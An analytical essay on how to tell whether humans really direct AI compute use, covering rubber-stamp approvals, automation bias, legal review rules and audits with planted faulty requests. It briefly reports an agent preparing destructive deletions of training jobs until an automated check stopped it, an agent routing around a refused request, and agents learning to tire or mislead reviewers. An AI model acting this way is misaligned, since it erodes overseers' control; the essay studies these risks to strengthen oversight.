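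The court treated one of the four drivers differently because nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the interview made real human involvement plausible. An interview is useful evidence because it happens outside the approval step and can turn up facts that the software doesn't have, but it doesn't prove that the interviewer was willing to change the outcome.

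The appeal court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets allowed it to withhold how its fraud detection worked. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, records €584,000 in penalties after a further ruling that October. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after the French regulator, CNIL, received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. This time, the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or blocked them temporarily or permanently for low ratings, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

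A rule requiring two approvers for computing jobs is weak evidence of human direction without cases in which the approvers affected the outcome. Alder could truthfully describe its own procedure just as Uber did, even if it had no such cases.

### What the law now asks of a reviewer

Recent European rules are more specific about the reviewer's position. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024) covers apps that organise paid work, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It allows only a human being to decide to close a worker's account. It also requires companies to give the people who oversee automated decisions the competence, training and authority to override those decisions, and it protects those people from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. That protection is the most useful part, because an employee who risks a bad appraisal for every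 refusal has formal authority but can't freely use it.

According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, British law banned fully automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, until 5 February 2026, and now lets companies make most of them if they provide safeguards. The definition of human involvement therefore now affects whether a company must provide those safeguards, and a company whose reviewers approve decisions without really considering them must do so.

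The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, sets out a test in draft guidance. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should do or have the following each time:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
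- take account of the relevant data

Companies should also keep a record of how the person took part. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because it happens long before any particular decision. But if a person sets a simple rule and a program only applies it, the ICO treats the decision as the person's. Its example is a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept.

An impact assessment by ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. The EU's equivalent right seems likely to survive. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states omitted a proposal to weaken it.

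All these laws concern decisions about people. Alder's comparison of data mixtures is not such a decision, so they don't require Alder to show that its manager read the request. An auditor could still ask the same questions, most of which apply to a computing job with little change.

### Looking for traces of a review

Auditors of large listed companies in the United States have long had to test whether managers' reviews work, such as a finance director's monthly check of the accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these auditors, warned in a 2013 practice alert that verifying a sign-off provides little or no evidence by itself about whether the control is effective. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the board's inspectors had found many weak audits over the previous three years, and testing of management reviews was among the problem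 areas.

The PCAOB's alert directs auditors to look beyond the signature and find out what the reviewer compared, how large a difference would have led to questions, what the reviewer investigated and whether anyone corrected the problems. An auditor at Alder could ask the research manager the same questions about ten approved requests. For the data-mixture job, good evidence would be a message asking whether 512 chips would be enough, the engineer's answer, and a later change to the request. If no request ever changed, the auditor could ask what would have made the manager refuse one. If the manager can't name anything, there was probably no standard for approval.

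Written comments are becoming weaker evidence of a human decision, since an AI agent can produce a sensible question and reply in seconds. An auditor would do better to have the manager explain the decision without notes, and to compare the comments with how the chips were used.

### Why careful people also agree with machines

An approver can meet all five conditions and still defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's advice. People may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

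Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students carried out simulated flight tasks, half with an automated aid that told them when something needed a response and half with only the instruments. The aid failed to flag six events. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, compared with 59% for students who had it. When the aid gave wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted, students followed them about 65% of the time.

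Specialists make the same mistakes as students. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

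The closest experiment to approving computing jobs tested how people respond to permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

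The testers worked in a practice environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than an engineer at work. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a general lack of interest in the task doesn't easily explain the decline from 17% to 5%. The decline suggests that each request makes people less likely to read the next.

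Alder's approval page could easily produce this behaviour. If an agent recommends each job and gives its reasons above the approval button, and the manager sees fifty of these pages in a morning, the agent will decide most of the jobs that the manager would otherwise have questioned.

### Can a required human make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Drawing on research of this kind, Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms. An agency can present the human reviewer as a safeguard and avoid the question of whether to use the algorithm at all. It can also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

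Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

In computing, the argument would count against a law that required only a named person's approval for every job above 100,000 chip-hours. Alder could comply by giving the research manager more jobs to approve. If an agent's job later did damage, Alder could show the manager's approval, and the executives who set the agent's goals might escape attention.

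One reply is that better design can make reviewers less deferential. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Participants liked these designs least, which may explain why they are uncommon. Green could accept this finding, since it is the kind of evidence agencies would have to provide. It is a reason not to give up on human review, and it is compatible with testing that review first.

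A human signer can also be useful without catching many errors, because the signer can be questioned. The foreclosure scandal came to light partly because lawyers could question a signer under oath. If a program had issued the papers, the lawyers would have had to find whoever was responsible for it. An investigator can likewise interview the named approver at Alder. This is a reason to record names, but a poor reason to believe that the people named made the decisions.

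Green's alternative, institutional approval, can be just as empty. A board can approve a year's compute budget in a minute at the end of a long meeting, after reading a summary that an agent wrote. Moving the decision to a higher level helps only if the people there have the time and willingness that the reviewers lacked.

### Approving the plan and stepping in by exception

The most important reply for large computing jobs is that people may direct more of the work if they approve less of it. On this view, a manager should set the purpose and budget, leave individual jobs to agents, and step in when something looks wrong. The manager would have few decisions to approve and time to think about each.

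Anthropic's data on Claude Code give this view some support. Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The 97% approval rate could be appropriate if nearly all the commands are harmless, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a better draft. But rejecting a plan changes what the agent does next, and a plan states a purpose, which a single command usually doesn't. People seem to refuse much more often when a refusal would affect the whole task.

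Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Over the same period, they go from interrupting Claude in about 5% of turns to about 9%, according to Blockchain News, where a turn is one stretch of Claude's work in response to the user.

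The rise in interruptions is modest, at four percentage points, and The Decoder concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often. New users also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse each action before it happens. With automatic approval, one turn can contain far more work, so 9% of turns might even mean fewer interruptions per hour. According to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's text, part of the growth in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they found annoying.

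Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. They may have stepped in less because Claude needed less correction or because they had stopped looking closely, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

Still, the data are consistent with experienced people no longer checking every action and saving their attention for moments that seem to matter. Two invented managers at Alder show the difference this could make. Both supervise an agent that runs forty experiments of about 4,300 chip-hours each. The first manager receives forty requests and approves each in ten seconds, spending less than seven minutes in total. The second spends an hour on the agent's plan, rejects one of its three lines of research, checks the results every morning and stops two experiments. Only the second manager changed what the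 chips ran, even though the log has forty approvals from the first and one from the second.

The second manager's advantage depends on how quickly the agent can use its budget:

most compute used between checks = chips available × hours between checks

If the agent may use 1,024 chips at once, it can use 24,576 chip-hours between daily checks, about a seventh of its grant of 172,032. With weekly checks, it can use the entire grant before anyone looks. The manager's review would then be too late to change how that grant was used, although it might still affect the next one.

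The manager also needs a way to notice trouble without relying on the agent. If the agent chooses which exceptions to report, the manager is in the same position as Skitka's students, who missed problems that the aid didn't mention. Opening a few experiments at random would help. ICO says that spot checks aren't enough for decisions about people, because the people whose cases nobody checks get no human involvement. That is a good reason when each driver or claimant has a right to a fair decision, but experiments have no such right, so checking a random few can be enough to keep the agent's work as a whole in line with what people want.

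How much a person has decided also depends on the wording of the grant. By the regulator's reasoning about payment cards, whoever wrote "Restart any job that stops because of a broken chip" has in effect decided every restart, while "Run whatever looks promising" leaves the judgement to the agent. People can still be in charge under an open grant if someone reads the results and has the power to end the grant. Without such a person, oversight by exception amounts to rubber-stamping, though it requires fewer approvals.

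Reviewing actions afterward is not enough when nobody can undo them. During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A review the next morning would have been too late to save the jobs.

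Anthropic began making this check the default in August 2026, starting with individual and small-team plans. The check may well be safer than a tired person's review, and a log that lists a program as the approver is accurate. But the check is meant to block commands that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and a pointless experiment on 1,024 chips may be none of these. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

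## How could such records be turned into a measure of human direction?

If Alder's records show who chose each job, who approved it and under what authority, an auditor can add up the jobs' chip-hours and estimate the share that people's own choices account for. Logs can supply most of the data for this estimate. A useful measure would also need to include tests of whether approvers would refuse a bad request, which require experiments on the approvers.

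### What existing proposals would report

The closest proposal is *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). It contains 14 metrics of how far AI has taken over AI research and development (R&D) and how well people can still oversee the work. The three below concern compute or decisions about it. "Sensitivity" means how much a company could lose by disclosing the data.

| Metric | What a company would report | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
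|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Researchers' answers about AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run or dividing compute among teams | Low to moderate | High |
| Distribution of compute | Operations used for each activity, such as training, experiments, the company's own agents and outside customers | Moderate to high | High |
| AI permission lists | Which actions AI systems may take, and how much human approval each action needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

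The first metric is a survey that companies could attach to the sign-off for a large run. The respondent would select the statements that apply, such as that AI generated the options, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. Alder's research manager could use it to record that an agent had proposed a job, which Slurm has no field for. But the answers are subjective, and researchers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations. METR (2026) reviewed a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the company's models and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. A survey at every sign-off would collect more answers, but they might not be more candid.

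For the second metric, Chan and colleagues suggest a program that labels jobs by activity as they reach the cluster. The labels would not identify the person behind each job. Permission lists contain a company's rules, but Chan and colleagues warn that practice may differ because exceptions may be easy to get and human approval "could be perfunctory".

None of the three metrics links an amount of compute to whoever decided how to use it. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research. They propose that companies disclose how much experimental compute agents can allocate at their own discretion. Google DeepMind has not published this figure for its agents. Companies would also list the decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run, and describe every case in which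 an agent made one of these decisions anyway.

### Four candidate measures

The four measures below are an illustration and come from none of these proposals. Three of them divide up all the chip-hours a company uses:

- **A named person's choice:** a record from before the job started shows that an identified person selected that job.
- **Standing authorisation:** a program selected or launched the job under permission that an identified person had given in advance.
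- **No traceable person:** the trail ends at a program or a shared login.

Suppose Alder's data team uses all of its 600,000 chip-hours in a quarter, and that Alder now requires a manager to approve every job, large or small, that no grant covers.

| Work | Chip-hours | Group |
|---|---|---|
| The data-mixture comparison, an engineer's idea | 172,032 | Named person's choice |
| Small jobs that engineers thought of | 7,968 | Named person's choice |
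| Jobs that an agent proposed and the research manager approved | 120,000 | Named person's choice, if the approvals were real decisions |
| Forty experiments that an agent chose within its grant | 172,032 | Standing authorisation |
| Nightly tests that an engineer set up in January | 67,968 | Standing authorisation |
| Jobs from a shared service account, with no grant number | 60,000 | No traceable person |

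If the manager's approvals count as people's choices, those choices account for 50% of the chip-hours and standing authorisations for 40%. If they don't count, the figures are 30% and 60%. In both cases, the remaining 10% can't be traced to a person. Any chip-hours that an inspector can't match to a declared job should go in that group too.

The 120,000 disputed chip-hours are the most important figure in the table. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) deals with a similar problem in classifying agents by how much they may do alone. If people approve an agent's actions as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than it is under the company's policy. By the same reasoning, Alder should count these jobs as the manager's choices only if separate evidence shows that the manager was really deciding. Until then, it should publish both percentages.

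The fourth measure is how few people account for the approvals. A simple count of names won't do, because one manager may approve nearly everything. Economists measure the concentration of a market by squaring each company's share and adding up the results, and the same method works here:

effective number of approvers = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

If three managers approve 80%, 10% and 10% of the chip-hours, the effective number is 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5. If each approves a third, it is 3. A low number can mean that one person holds most of the power over the chips, or that one person has more requests than anybody could read. An auditor would have to look at that person's workload to tell which.

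### Should a measure count jobs or chip-hours?

Suppose the team runs 1,000 jobs in another quarter, again using 600,000 chip-hours in total. Agents start 990 small jobs, and people start 10 large ones that use 80% of the chip-hours.

| Who started the jobs | Jobs | Chip-hours | Average per job | Share of jobs | Share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 480,000 | 48,000 | 1% | 80% |
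| Agents | 990 | 120,000 | 121 | 99% | 20% |

People start 1% of Alder's jobs but 80% of its computing, so the result depends on whether jobs are counted equally or weighted by chip-hours. Chip-hours are better for measuring what the hardware is used for. They are also harder to distort, because an agent that splits one experiment into fifty jobs raises the job count but not the total time on the chips.

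Still, the 80% could greatly overstate how much people directed the work. If the agents' small experiments determined which data and settings went into the ten large jobs, agents made many of the choices in jobs that people started. One very large run can also dominate the total. If the data team from the first example also ran a training job of 5 million chip-hours that an executive had chosen, the share from named people's choices would rise from 50% to 95%, with no change in who picks the experiments. Alder should therefore report large runs separately and give the share of jobs alongside the share of chip-hours.

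Company-wide averages have a similar weakness. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may take some part in most of a company's work while agents lead every task in one line of research. They propose flagging any such line. At Alder, agents could have chosen every experiment on translated text without changing the overall figure much.

Anthropic's index of automation is closer to a count of jobs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, says that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general request while people supervise. Since the 26% is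 a share of tasks, the work Claude led could have used a large or a small share of the compute. The ratings are also an AI system's judgement of how much AI does, so people should check a random sample of them.

### Why an approval rate can't reveal rubber-stamping

The obvious way to test the manager's approvals is to see how many requests the manager refuses. Suppose one reviewer is perfect, and 2% of the requests that reach this reviewer are bad. Another reviewer catches only a fifth of bad requests, but 10% of the requests are bad. If neither refuses a good request, then:

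approval rate = 1 − (share of requests that are bad × share of bad requests caught)

| For every 1,000 requests | Perfect reviewer | Poor reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 20 | 100 |
| Bad requests refused | 20 | 20 |
| Bad requests approved | 0 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |

To tell these reviewers apart, an auditor needs an independent estimate of how many requests are bad. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing how often a reviewer overrides a machine with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes isn't reviewing. If outside experts examined a random sample of Alder's requests and judged 10% of them bad, a manager who refused 2% could have caught at most a fifth of the bad ones. Experts often disagree about which experiments are worth running, so the estimate would be rough.

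A rising approval rate is also ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The table compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
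| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also need fewer comments, and the study has no direct measure of the code's quality.

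### Signs that a review made a difference

Review time is more informative when an auditor compares it with the length of the material. At 240 words a minute, a 6,000-word research plan takes 25 minutes to read. If the manager had the plan open for two minutes and hadn't seen it before, they can't have read the whole plan before approving it.

Review time must be measured as the time a reviewer spends actively reading, not the time a request waits for an answer. In the study of code reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, even as comments became rarer. Yu and colleagues suspect that requests sat in longer queues. A company that reported only the time to approval could therefore seem to be getting more careful while its reviewers were doing less.

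Changes to a request are useful evidence of human direction only if they alter the job, so spelling corrections don't count. Alder could also have the manager record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests, and report how often the two differ.

Refusals and cancellations should count only if they took effect. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one participant described refusing several of an agent's requests, but the agent then continued by another method. Alder should therefore search later jobs for the code and data in each refused request. It could then report how many chip-hours went to different work because of a refusal.

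The records must also distinguish approval of one action from permission for a whole session, since some coding tools offer both. Permission for a session is a standing authorisation, even if the log shows it as one approval. An approval dated after the job started shouldn't count. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly says that an agent that asks after taking an irreversible action is only notifying the person.

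These signs are all better than an approval rate, but a careful manager who receives only excellent requests would still make few changes and refuse none. An auditor can solve this problem by controlling which requests the manager receives.

### Planting faulty requests

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how often people override flawed proposals that testers have planted. At Alder, the test could work like this:

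1. An auditor writes 40 requests that look real but contain a serious fault. One might compare two data mixtures whose settings files are identical. Another might ask for 1,024 chips to repeat an experiment that finished last week.
2. Experts with plenty of time try to find the faults. The auditor replaces any request whose fault they can't see, because it would test the request form and not the manager.
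3. The auditor mixes the 40 requests with about 2,000 genuine ones over a quarter.
4. If the manager approves a planted request, the scheduler blocks it before it uses any chips.
5. The auditor counts the faults that the manager caught and the good requests that the manager refused.

Suppose the manager catches 12 of the 40, or 30%. Another set of 40 faults might have produced a somewhat different result, so the auditor should report a range. A standard formula for the range, the Wilson interval, is:

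(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share caught (0.3), *n* is the number of faults (40), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is roughly 18% to 45%. That is enough to conclude that the manager misses most faults of this kind, but not to detect a modest change. If the manager caught 18 of 40 the next quarter, the improvement could easily be due to chance. With 120 caught out of 400, the interval would narrow to about 26% to 35%, but the auditor would need ten times as many planted requests.

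A 30% catch rate means that a pointless request from an agent would probably have run, so the manager's approvals are weak evidence of human direction. The rate is not the share of approvals that were real decisions. With such a result, Alder should move the 120,000 disputed chip-hours to standing authorisation and report 30% for named people's choices, not 50%.

Other fields have long used this method. Pistillo and colleagues note that American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results the testers already know. They add that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how much reviewers catch on an ordinary day.

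The choice of faults matters too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. People may have the same weakness, so some of Alder's planted requests should leave out something important, such as the other work waiting for the chips. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Alder's auditor would need to check that the planted faults are realistic, and to count false alarms, because a manager who refused every request would catch all 40 faults.

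To find out who chooses between two reasonable experiments, which planted faults don't test, an auditor could take pairs of about equal merit and toss a coin to decide which one the agent recommends. A manager who ignored the recommendation would still pick the recommended experiment about half the time. If the manager picked it 80% of the time, recommending an experiment instead of its rival would have raised its chance of selection from 20% to 80%. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour.

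### What happens when the measure matters

A measure usually becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Chan and colleagues expect that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Alder could do this in several ways without falsifying a log:

| What Alder could do | Effect on the figures | How an auditor could respond |
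|---|---|---|
| Have agents work inside engineers' login sessions | More jobs appear under people's names | Read the instructions behind a random sample of jobs |
| Combine many experiments into one large request | One click covers more chip-hours | Ask the approver what each part was for |
| Expect managers to change one request in ten | Changes become common but trivial | Count only changes that altered the job |
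| Schedule a big human-chosen run for the week under review | The share of people's choices rises | Choose the week afterwards |
| Warn managers about planted faults | The catch rate rises | Vary the faults and keep their timing secret |

A measure of human direction would need to cover more than a week, because one large run can dominate a week's total. Anthropic's first figures on how it divides its compute cover a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026, according to IT之家, though there is no sign that Anthropic chose that week to make itself look good.

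Agents could also distort the measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on attacks that tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. An agent rewarded in training for getting jobs approved might learn to write such summaries without anyone intending it.

At worst, a company would require a person to click on every job so it could report that people approve 100% of its computing. Managers would then have less time for each request, and human direction could fall as the reported figure rose. Publishing the share of planted faults that managers catch, alongside the share of chip-hours they approve, would discourage this because overloaded managers would miss more faults.

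### The privacy of the people who approve

A measure like this requires a company to monitor its own staff. One of Chan and colleagues' other metrics would use software to record how researchers spend their time, possibly with AI that categorises what is on their screens. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that employees might object. Alder's version would record what each person approved, how long they spent reading, and how many planted faults they missed.

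Much of this information can stay private. An auditor needs names to trace a job and interview the approver, but a published report needs only totals. Alder could also withhold individual test results from the managers who decide pay and promotion. Using the results for those decisions would be intrusive and unfair, since an interval of 18% to 45% is far too wide to rank one manager against another. It would also encourage people to refuse good requests to be safe. Staff should know that planted requests exist, but not when to expect them.

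### Who could collect and audit the data?

Only the company has the complete job list, so it has to collect the data. An outsider then has to check the data, and companies have strong reasons to limit what outsiders see. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR interviewed roughly 15 employees for its assessment of Anthropic but did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems. Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check of how much compute Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped midway through the assessment. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is a good model for other auditors.

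Percentages are easier to disclose than amounts. Chan and colleagues rate compute data as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's total resources and how productively it uses them. Reporting that 30% of research chip-hours came from named people's choices reveals neither. For more detailed figures, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly published as industry-wide totals. Such totals protect companies poorly when only a few report. With three companies, each can subtract its own figure and learn the combined figure of the other two.

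A new California law sets up certification for independent organisations that review AI systems for safety risks, with standards of independence for AI auditors, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Recommendations that the state released in November would go further and require independent verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). They are not yet law. Auditors who look for safety risks have no particular reason to ask who chose an experiment, so a standard would have to require them to ask. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal standards centre to write one. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to bring in could start sooner, but the company would still control their access.

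The audit need not be large. An auditor could pick 100 chip-hours at random from the quarter and identify the job each belonged to. Jobs would come up in proportion to the computing they used, so the sample would estimate shares of chip-hours. Financial auditors sample money in the same way. If 50 of the 100 led to a named person's choice, the true share would probably lie between 40% and 60%. For each sampled chip-hour, the auditor would look for the job request, the instruction behind it and the approval, then ask the person named to explain the job. If the records led only to a shared login, the auditor would record no traceable person, even if Alder later offered a name.
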